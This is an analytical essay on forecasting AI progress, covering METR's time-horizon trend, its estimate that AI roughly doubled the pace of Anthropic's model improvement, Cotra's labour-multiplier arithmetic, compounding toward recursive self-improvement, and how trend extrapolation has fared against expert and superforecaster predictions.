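The speed-up may also come partly from the tests. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* notes that benchmark designers released many new tests of maths, coding and multi-step reasoning from 2024 onward, just as reasoning models appeared. These tests separate slightly better models from slightly worse ones about one and a half times as sharply as older tests do. METR's tasks may have a similar problem because they combine a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones.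 Long tasks magnify small differences between models because they require many steps. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 50-step task 61% of the time, but at 98% per step it completes the task only 36% of the time. METR's line bends at about the point where models began to move from the short tasks to the long ones.

If this explanation is correct, the bend is weaker evidence that AI itself began to improve faster. But the explanation is not a reason to return to the seven-month trend for time horizons, because forecasts now concern long tasks, and progress on those has followed the steeper line.

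### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic raised the possibility of a further speed-up caused by AI itself. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks (including scores for unreleased models), training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

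Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that, on well-specified tasks, progress is about twice as fast as in the period from March 2024 to October 2025. The uncertainty was wide, and a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the assessors.

The published evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's own version of the ECI, called AECI. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. That could mean the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

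METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it thought other causes had probably contributed in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. AI was not yet making major contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, so the speed-up came largely from people doing research with AI's help. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

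To avoid helping competitors, Anthropic redacted evidence that includes METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, its analysis of bottlenecks and its forecasts. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The published index also has a weakness, because Anthropic's models are getting close to the maximum score on more and more of its benchmarks.

Anthropic's own statements had been somewhat more cautious. In a public document in August, it said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of that document put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)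 judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by July.

In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist proposed a different cause: Anthropic may simply have started large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did. The 2024 speed-up came almost entirely from OpenAI, whose models then led the field, while Anthropic's models showed no such change until their own twofold speed-up in late 2025. Each company has therefore sped up once, and the best models overall are not improving four times as fast as before 2024. If Anthropic did start later, its pace should now level off, whereas a speed-up driven by AI research should keep growing as the models improve. One year of data is too little to tell which explanation is right.

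The combined revenue of several companies can grow at an accelerating rate even when each company's growth rate is steady. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing eight times a year in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three to four times a year throughout, and Anthropic ten times. The total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it rose. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 9 and grows 3.5 times a year, and another starts with 1 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2 times in the first year, 5.1 times in the second and 6.6 times in the third.

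Some of Anthropic's gain may also have been a single jump. Mythos is a line of models above Opus, previously the company's largest. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump when Mythos arrived, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, fitted quite well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks that the public models alone could support a jump with no change of pace, but that the scores of unreleased models rule it out. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) A jump followed by a smaller speed-up would still be an upward break, though a weaker one than METR's central estimate.

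The ECI gives another reason for caution. The faster line on METR's chart rises by about 29 points a year. The original conversion was about five ECI points per doubling of the time horizon. If that also applies to Anthropic's version of the ECI, the faster line implies a doubling about every two months, and the pace before October 2025 implies one about every four. But the time horizons of public models continued to double about every four months. Anthropic's unreleased models may have moved ahead of the public ones, or the conversion may no longer hold.

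For a forecast of the best public model from any company, the estimate that includes all developers is more relevant than the one for Anthropic alone. A four-month doubling time already includes any speed-up from AI assistance that had reached public models by late 2026, so multiplying that pace by two would count part of the speed-up twice.

### From a twofold speed-up to tenfold labour

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. She starts from the idea that a model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by what Anthropic calls compute multipliers, which are improvements in algorithms and design that get more out of the same compute.

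When two quantities multiply, their growth rates add. If training compute grows at rate c and the multipliers grow at rate m, overall progress is c + m. To double that without faster growth in compute, the multipliers must grow at:

2(c + m) − c = 2m + c

The multipliers must now grow at 2 + c/m times their old rate, where c is the rate at which compute had been growing and m is the multipliers' old rate. If compute had been growing half as fast as the multipliers, they must now grow 2.5 times as fast as before. If the two had been growing equally fast, the multipliers must grow 3 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

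Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, using a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for output that depends on several inputs:

rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

With no extra compute for experiments, making discoveries twice as fast takes four times the labour, and three times as fast takes nine times. Maintaining the faster pace takes still more, because researchers use up the easier ideas sooner. The company keeps hiring at about the old rate, so AI has to make up a growing shortfall. Cotra estimates that after several months labour would have to increase perhaps tenfold, with considerable uncertainty in both directions.

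The result depends heavily on the first number. The table shows the results of applying the same two steps to METR's range, before adjusting for ideas getting harder to find.

| Overall speed-up | Speed-up in compute multipliers | Increase in labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.5 to 1.6 times | 2.1 to 2.6 times |
| 2 times | 2.5 to 3 times | 6 to 9 times |
| 3 times | 4 to 5 times | 16 to 25 times |

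If AI caused only 80% of a twofold speed-up, as METR guessed, it would have to increase labour about five- to sevenfold.

Cotra uses "a tenfold increase" to mean that every researcher works as if ten days passed for each day in the outside world. This is a larger gain than giving each researcher a team of ten, since a team of ten people rarely gets ten times as much done. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the spring of 2026, defines a fourfold increase in the same way. Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having its technical staff do four hours of work in every hour without AI. Thinking, writing and meetings would all have to go four times as fast. The post describes it as very unlikely that Anthropic had reached even this level.

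Anthropic's staff informally report that internal models make them about 12 times as productive, which Cotra says agrees surprisingly well with her estimate. These reports are weak support for it. In a May review of an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff, METR (2026) criticised the small sample and how the company had framed the questions, and cited its own earlier research showing that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* shows that lines of code per engineer per day had risen eightfold by the second quarter of 2026, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

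Cotra's calculation is useful mainly for checking whether someone's beliefs about AI progress are consistent. If AI alone has doubled the pace of progress, and experiments matter as much as labour, then AI should also have multiplied research labour several times over. Anyone who finds that unbelievable has a reason to think that the speed-up was smaller, or that something other than AI caused much of it.

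### Will the acceleration compound?

A better model speeds up research, which produces the next model sooner, which speeds up research again. Cotra's one-year extrapolation to superintelligence (AI that far surpasses the best human experts) assumes that this loop continues. She calls further speed-ups a reasonable default expectation as models improve. METR found no obvious bottleneck, which supports this, although outsiders cannot check that part of its work. Some people who follow the subject closely had expected much less acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

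Cotra's own calculation assumes that experiments need computing power and that ideas get harder to find. Both assumptions are also reasons to doubt that progress will compound. Whether progress accelerates depends on whether each improvement in AI adds enough research labour to overcome both obstacles.

Suppose that each doubling of the time horizon raises effective research labour by 50%. If compute for experiments stays fixed, the rate of discovery rises by a factor of √1.5, or about 1.22. If the next doubling also takes 10% more research than the last, the pace rises by a factor of 1.22/1.10, or 1.11, and the doubling takes about 90% as long. If it takes 30% more research, the pace falls by a factor of 0.94, and the doubling takes 6% longer. AI makes researchers much more productive with each doubling in both cases, but progress accelerates only in the first.

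These percentages are illustrative, and nobody outside the companies has good figures for them. The example also leaves out hiring and buying more chips, which push progress forward. These help less as the pace rises, because their growth depends on how much time passes, while researchers use up ideas with every doubling. A company that reaches a doubling in two months instead of four has half as long to hire people and build data centres.

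The square root may itself overstate the speed-up. According to the formula, multiplying labour by 100 speeds up discovery tenfold, even with no extra chips. But researchers often have to wait for the result of one experiment before they can design the next. If a fifth of a project's time goes to experiments that cannot run any faster, the project can go at most five times as fast, however quickly AI does the rest. Such a limit would still allow the twofold speed-up that METR found, but it would end the compounding sooner than Cotra's formula implies.

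### Infinitely many doublings in 40 months

A simple model of compounding assumes that the next doubling takes d months and each later one takes a fraction r of the time of the one before. The total time for all of them is:

T = d + dr + dr² + dr³ + …

Everything after the first term is r times the whole sum, so T = d + rT, which gives:

T = d/(1 − r)

With d = 4 and r = 0.9, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months. The table compares this trend with a steady doubling time of four months, starting from the 40-hour horizon of November 2026.

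| Number of doublings | Horizon | At a steady four months | With each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,280 hours | 20 months | 16 months |
| 10 | 41,000 hours | 40 months | 26 months |
| 20 | 42 million hours | 80 months | 35 months |
| 30 | 43 billion hours | 120 months | 38 months |

Forty months from November 2026 is March 2030, but that date is not a forecast of when anything will happen. Under the formula, the hundredth doubling takes about five minutes. METR needs at least one to two weeks to test a new model, and companies need far longer to train one. Well before the 40 months are up, some step will take longer than the formula allows, and r will no longer be 0.9. The formula can't be used to predict what AI would be able to do at that point.

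The 40-month total is also very sensitive to r. The total is 20 months if r = 0.8 and 80 months if r = 0.95, and it has no limit if r = 1. Some kinds of acceleration never lead to an infinite value. For example, if the number of doublings per year rises by a fixed percentage every calendar year, the horizon grows faster than exponentially but stays finite on every date. The horizon becomes infinite only if the speed-up depends strongly enough on the capability already reached.

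Existing data cannot determine r, because three doublings that take 4.4, 4 and 3.6 months add up to 12 months, the same as three steady doublings of four months each. If r is 0.9, the horizon would reach about 420 hours in November 2027, compared with 320 hours at the steady pace. A forecast of superintelligence within a year therefore depends on much stronger feedback than this, or on unreleased models already being far ahead of the public ones.

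The steady four-month doubling time is therefore the better baseline, and compounding should be treated as a possible break from the trend, with its own probability. That probability should rise sharply if public models keep doubling their horizons in under three months for a year or more. A return to a doubling time of six or seven months would suggest that the faster pace since 2024 was temporary.

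## How well has assuming continued trends predicted AI so far?

A tournament that began in 2022 tested trend extrapolation against 169 people's forecasts about AI, climate technology, nuclear weapons and other subjects. Some of the forecasters were experts in those fields, and others were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting political events. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the participants with two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, and perhaps slightly more accurate than the no-change rule, but it did not beat extrapolation.

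The questions somewhat favored the rules, since many were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. But the participants did badly on AI by any standard. On average, superforecasters gave a 9.7% chance, and experts a 24.6% chance, to the results that AI systems later achieved on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI reached the olympiad's gold-medal standard in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely and experts 8.6%.

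The same people expected too much of green technology, so general pessimism about technology doesn't explain these misses. The median expert thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air that year as the machines actually removed.

### Forecasts from the LEAP panel

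The institute started a larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff at AI companies and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. On many questions, each person gives a median and a range, from the 25th to the 75th percentile, that should contain the outcome half the time.

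In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored the panel's forecasts and the ones he made as a member. The table combines his figures with those in the institute's reports on two of the surveys, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

| Measure | Panel's median | Todd's forecast | Outcome |
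|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Experts: 75% by 2030 | 32% at the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score | Experts: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 23% at the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Experts: 3.4 hours; superforecasters: 3.5 hours | 6 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
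| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $225 billion for leading AI companies | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | About 4% | Not given | 5.7% |

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most and that experts did somewhat better. Three of his own five formal forecasts fell within his stated range, or looked likely to, and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred. If his ranges ran from the 25th to the 75th percentile, a well-calibrated forecaster should expect about two misses in five. Two misses would also fall on the same side half the time by chance, so their size is more informative than their number.

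The weakest of these comparisons uses LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems. According to a note appended to the institute's report, the set had only 15 problems. The best four models had each solved one, or 7%. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved five, which matched the experts' forecast for 2030. But the earlier models had solved three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two that no model had solved before.

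FrontierMath has hundreds of problems, according to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, so its scores are less noisy than those of smaller benchmarks. The best score rose from 2% in late 2024 to 40.7% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The odds of a correct answer therefore doubled about five times in 13 months. Extending this rate for another nine months would have predicted 89% for September 2026, close to the actual 94%.

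However, four of the five doublings came from one model, OpenAI's o3, which scored 24% in December 2024. Someone who measured the trend from o3 onward would have seen little more than one doubling in the next year and predicted 55%. Both methods beat Todd's forecast of 32%, although he made it months before the 40.7% result. He writes that he had not fully appreciated that going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%.

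### Two ways of being too slow

Some forecasters underestimate progress because they refuse to extrapolate, and others because they extrapolate the slower of two plausible trends. The experts' forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro contain both errors. Suppose that each doubling of a model's time horizon multiplies its odds of success on this test by 1.7 to 2, as it does on METR's tasks. If the score starts at one problem in 15 and the horizon doubles every seven months, it should reach 15% to 19% after one year and 87% to 96% after five.

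The experts' 14% for 2026 is close to what the slower trend implied, but their 33% for the end of 2030 is far below it. The 2030 forecast makes sense only if you expect progress to slow sharply after the first year, and predicting such a break in the trend needs a reason.

The panel's error on the 80% time horizon was entirely due to the choice of trend. The longest horizon METR had measured when the survey opened on 20 April 2026 was 1.5 hours. If that doubled every seven months, it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which was the median expert's forecast. If it doubled every four months, it would reach 6.4 hours, close to Todd's forecast of 6. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview version of Anthropic's Mythos.

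Even a good forecaster can give too much weight to the slower trend. Cotra came third of 421 people in a survey of predictions for 2025. In January 2026, her median forecast was that the longest 50% horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. Reaching 24 hours would then take only one more doubling in ten months, which would be slower than even the old trend.

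That estimate was a weak basis for a revision because its confidence interval was so wide, and Cotra also looked at the individual tasks. METR's collection had 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. In March, Cotra wrote that it was "no longer very plausible" that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks by December. Her new guess for the task length at which they would fail half the time was over 100 hours.

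That correction may have gone too far. By November the best models had reached a time horizon of about 40 hours, a human work week, which was her original 80th percentile. METR had changed its tasks by then, so the comparison is rough. Still, doubling Opus 4.5's five hours every four months gives 48 hours for the end of the year, which is closer to the November figure than either of her medians.

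Cotra's January forecast was a reasonable response to uncertainty about the trend. A seven-month doubling time implied 18 hours and a four-month doubling time implied 48. Weighting the two equally on a logarithmic scale gives 29 hours, but she gave the slower trend more weight. Todd did much the same in early 2025, when it was unclear whether the faster pace since 2024 would last, and many of his forecasts fell about halfway between the two trends. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made the same correction as Cotra, cutting its assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5.

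### A famous maths problem, 28 years early

The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when AI would solve a long-standing problem like the Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose those seven problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one. According to Todd, the median answer was about 2054. Despite a year of progress, that was no earlier than the median in the previous survey, from 2023, which VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reported as 27 years away, or about 2050.

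In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Its models had found the solution. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

People who followed AI closely were also far off, though by less. In the late summer of 2025, the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave less than 30%. Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027. The median forecast on the Metaculus question *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was December 2035, but only 17 people had answered, and the question also required a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few to predict the result, a forecast that the AI critic Gary Marcus called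 "pure fantasy".

Trend extrapolation deserves only part of the credit here, because no measured trend connected answering exam questions to solving Millennium problems. Todd had expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas, and he could not have learned how wide it was from benchmark scores. The trend did give a reason to doubt the 2054 date, since thirty years contains 51 doublings at the old seven-month rate. Anyone who accepted that date had to believe either that the trend would end long before then or that 51 doublings would barely be enough.

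### Forecasts that were about right, or too fast

The survey in which Cotra came third is the best evidence against Todd's claim that "almost everyone" was too slow. AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, ran it from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 (Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). It recruited mainly through its newsletter and social media, so respondents were unusually interested in AI. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the outcomes at the end of 2025.

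| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
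| Americans naming computers or technological advance as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

People surveyed about AI progress in 2025 expected it to be rapid and were roughly right about benchmarks. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, which helped some of those who answered later. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* notes that the median FrontierMath forecast from people who answered before the announcement was already out of date by the end of 2024, a year before its target date.

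Extrapolating the recent trend would have underestimated revenue even with perfect data. Many respondents assumed that revenue would grow two to three times a year, as it had in the recent past. Epoch AI found that their starting figure was also several months old, and that the true value at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Tripling that gives $19.2 billion, still well below the outcome, because revenue grew 4.8 times.

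*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) went further than any trend baseline because it assumed that AI would increasingly speed up AI research. Actual progress has been somewhat slower than in its scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the figure to 70–90%. Todd cites this range in calling the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts. At 75% of the pace, an event that the scenario places 12 months after its start would happen after 16 months.

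The scenario's writers assigned these grades themselves, and the grades depend on what they count. For the August assessment, they dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, where the best model had reached 74.5%. Part of the improvement may therefore come from dropping those predictions. The February grade for time horizons was 104% when measured against the pace of the forecasters' central model, but 66% against the curve they had originally published, which contained an error.

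By November, the scenario seemed to have underestimated how much AI would speed up research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that the speedup had reached a level the scenario had not expected for another five months, and wrote that this surprised them. Their calculation relied on METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had doubled in pace, mostly because of AI, but the true figure could plausibly have been as low as 1.3 times.

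Some famous predictions overestimated how fast AI would progress. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five well-known forecasts that it considers settled and counts four as misses. The misses include Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site deliberately collects the "loudest" predictions, so its 20% success rate does not represent forecasters in general. Todd found that company leaders were only a little too optimistic. Someone who expected their six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done well.

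Todd and most of the LEAP panel correctly predicted that AI would have no large effects on GDP or employment by late 2026. According to Constantin's *Stanford AI100 report* (2026), a Stanford study panel judged in November that AI "is not yet paying its way". Predicting ordinary GDP growth was also trend extrapolation. Someone who extended the trends in both GDP and benchmark scores would have predicted both well, though the combination might have seemed odd in advance.

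### Solar panels, birth rates, aircraft and Spain

Official forecasters outside AI have also been too quick to predict that a trend would level off. The International Energy Agency's annual *World Energy Outlook* repeatedly showed new solar installations flattening, but they kept growing, as Scott Alexander recounts in Astral Codex Ten. The world installed roughly 17 gigawatts of solar power in 2010 and roughly 600 in 2024, an average of about 29% growth a year. Growth was less regular than Alexander suggests, since installations barely rose in 2012 or 2018, but it picked up again both times. The agency describes its projections as scenarios based on government policies, so readers who treated them as forecasts are partly at fault.

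The United Nations has similarly kept projecting that declines in countries' birth rates would soon slow, but the declines continued. South Korea's rate fell from 1.24 children per woman in 2015 to 0.72 in 2023, then rose slightly in 2024, so extending the downward trend indefinitely would have failed too. Alexander adds that researchers at Wharton fitted a flattening curve to METR's AI time horizons in early 2026, and that the next model far exceeded it.

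The airspeed record shows the opposite error. A German propeller plane set a record of 755 kilometres an hour in 1939, and an American SR-71 reached about 3,530 in 1976, doubling the record about every 17 years. If that trend had continued, the record would now be around 28,000 kilometres an hour, roughly the speed of a satellite in low orbit, but the 1976 record still stands. Alexander argues that each type of engine improved until it reached its limit and a better one replaced it, and that after the last type nobody wanted to pay for a successor.

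Spain's economic growth broke from its trend without reaching any physical limit. The economy grew by more than 3% a year for about a decade before 2008, helped by a boom in building and borrowing. A forecaster in 2007 who extended growth of 3.5% a year would have expected the economy to be 41% larger by 2017. Instead, after a long slump, it had only just passed its earlier peak by then.

An observer looking only at the trend lines could not have told that solar power's growth would continue after 2010 and that Spain's would not continue after 2007. The growth had different causes. Solar panels got cheaper as factories made more of them, and they still supplied a tiny share of the world's electricity, whereas Spain's growth depended on debt that households and banks could not keep adding. Cases like these also don't show how often trends break, because people remember them for being striking.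 The periods of progress that AI Impacts collected are better evidence of that, though there are few of them.

### How much does 18 months of success prove?

Todd's review covers about 18 months, and its results are not independent of one another. The same few models produced the maths and coding scores, and customers paid for those models because they had improved. If the models had stopped improving in 2025, nearly all the cautious forecasts would have looked accurate at the same time.

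A standard formula shows how little the number of questions matters in such a case. If n results all have a correlation of ρ with one another, their average carries as much information as this many independent results:

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Eighteen months of good results on many benchmarks is close to one independent observation, because the results are correlated. If the correlation is 0.8, five results are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and so are 50. Nobody has measured the correlation, so 0.8 is only an illustration, but any high value gives a similar number.

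The blog Planned Obsolescence reported in 2023 that progress in language models had surprised most experts in 2022 and again in 2023. Forecasts from the 2022 tournament also turned out too low. Experts have therefore underestimated AI in several separate periods. This is better evidence that experts are too cautious than that the trend will continue, because it doesn't show when progress will stop.

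Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the chance of a slowdown is 8% a year or 30% a year. The trend has an 88% chance of continuing for 18 months without a slowdown at the lower rate, and a 59% chance at the higher one. If it does continue, this person should now think the lower rate is 60% likely, and their expected chance of a slowdown in the next year falls from 19% to about 17%. A run of accurate extrapolations should therefore have changed many people's minds about how capable AI would be in 2026, but lowered their estimate of the risk of a slowdown in 2027 by only a couple of percentage points.

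### Success on capabilities has not carried over to politics

In *Forecasting alpha is running out* ("alpha" is investors' slang for an edge over the market), Nardo (2026) argues that the best AI forecasters earned their reputation on technical questions, where they took straight lines on logarithmic charts seriously when others did not. Nardo's main example is Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021). Kokotajlo correctly predicted that chatbots would write notes to themselves while reasoning and then develop into agents, and he came close on the size of the largest training run of 2024. He also predicted a great surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into separate ideological zones, including a Christian one. The split did not happen, and he has said that the propaganda fell short of what he expected.

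*AI 2027* has a similar record. It predicted that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026, but Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot still compete with one another. Lifland and colleagues say their biggest error was overestimating public attention to AI, although they think a different survey question might have shown a larger increase. The AI Digest respondents also overestimated public concern, by a factor of three. In all these cases, forecasters who were right or too cautious about the technology expected society to react sooner than it did.

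Nardo's evidence comes largely from one forecaster and his colleagues. It also doesn't show that trend extrapolation fails in politics, because the failed predictions were guesses about new developments rather than extensions of a measured trend. Predicting "no change" would have been right in most of these cases, but that rule fails once something does change. By Nardo's account, little happened in the politics of AI until mid-2026, when it began to change after Anthropic's Mythos appeared. Nardo lists questions that can't be answered from a chart, such as whether the United States and China will negotiate over AI or race, and whether tension over Taiwan will disrupt the supply of chips.

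## Does a steady line on a benchmark mean steady progress in real work?

A forecaster can predict a benchmark trend exactly and still be wrong about progress in real work, because the benchmark measures something narrower. METR's chart mostly reflects how well AI models do on software tasks that come with full instructions and that a computer can mark. People who cite it usually care about something else, such as when AI will be able to run a research project. The chart helps them only if its scores are a good measure of ability on the tested kind of task and that ability carries over to ordinary work. In the autumn of 2026, researchers and commentators raised doubts about both conditions.

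### The flat stretch between two minutes and half an hour

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a human makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on METR's own data, covering 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They used a more flexible formula:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂ t)

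Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the human time for the task, α is the model's ability and β is a slope that all models share. METR's version has no f, so difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian let f be any smooth curve that never falls, and chose the shape that best fitted the results.

The curve is close to a straight line over most of its length but nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes, which means half-hour tasks are only slightly harder for AI models than two-minute ones. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equally large on METR's chart.

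To check whether the extra flexibility improved predictions, the two statisticians divided METR's 79 task families into five groups. They fitted the formulas to four groups at a time and predicted the results on the fifth. The flexible formula was more accurate than the straight line on all 12 of their measures. Much of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from around the time of GPT-4. For the strongest models, the formulas gave almost the same answers.

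A constant doubling time doesn't mean steady progress if difficulty rises more slowly over some range of task lengths. Suppose that difficulty rises a quarter as fast between 2 and 30 minutes as it does elsewhere, and that AI's ability grows at a pace that normally doubles the horizon every seven months. Going from 2 minutes to 30 takes about four doublings, which would normally take 27 months, but the best models would cover this range in about seven. The horizon would grow faster without any change in the pace of AI progress. If the horizon instead kept doubling every seven months in this range, ability would have to be growing at only a quarter of its usual pace.

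METR's published horizons show no such leap. METR calculates each horizon from a model's results across the whole set of tasks, so a flat stretch in one part of the range has little effect on the horizon. Nguyen and Fithian's estimates of ability, once rescaled, almost exactly matched METR's horizons, with an R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match. METR's chart therefore works well as a chart of general ability at software tasks, labelled in hours. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. The constant doubling time is still evidence of steady progress, but it is weaker evidence of which tasks a model can do.

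The best models passed the flat part of the curve some time ago, so its shape at longer task lengths is the bigger concern. The longest tasks in METR's version 1.1 take about 30 hours, while forecasts for 2028 concern tasks that take hundreds or thousands of hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising in a straight line at those lengths. If each doubling in task length beyond one day is twice as hard as the doublings below one day, a four-month doubling time will become eight months even if AI progress doesn't slow. If each is half as hard, the doubling time will become two months, and either change would look like a break in the trend.

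The study also found that repeated attempts at a task carry less information than METR's formula assumes. In METR's data, a model's attempts at the same task all succeeded or all failed 83% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent. Running a model eight times on one task is therefore a poor substitute for giving it eight different tasks, and METR has few very long tasks.

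Across METR's full set of tasks, how long a task takes people is a good predictor of whether AI will succeed at it. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier research that found a much weaker link between the two for questions about videos and for a broad range of paid work. Where the link is weak, a model's time horizon is a poor guide to which tasks it can do.

### Work that a computer cannot mark

Because software does most of the marking, METR can test models on hundreds of tasks, and AI companies can train models on similar ones. Reinforcement learning requires every attempt to be graded, and a computer can run a program's tests thousands of times at little cost. But when someone chooses a research direction, nobody may know for months whether the choice was good. Epoch AI cautions that the speed-up of 2024 may not extend to such work.

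For METR's November update, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models graded philosophical arguments, which they did less well than people. In another, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of these tests useful, but that newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" at designing them, while models from a year earlier were clearly below it. The bar is apparently lower than real usefulness. Faisal, describing the same update, writes that no model cleared the bar.

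Models have therefore improved at this kind of work too, but two verbal grades a year apart aren't enough to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. A forecaster who extends METR's line to judgement-heavy work assumes that models are improving at it as fast as at programming, and nobody has measured whether they are.

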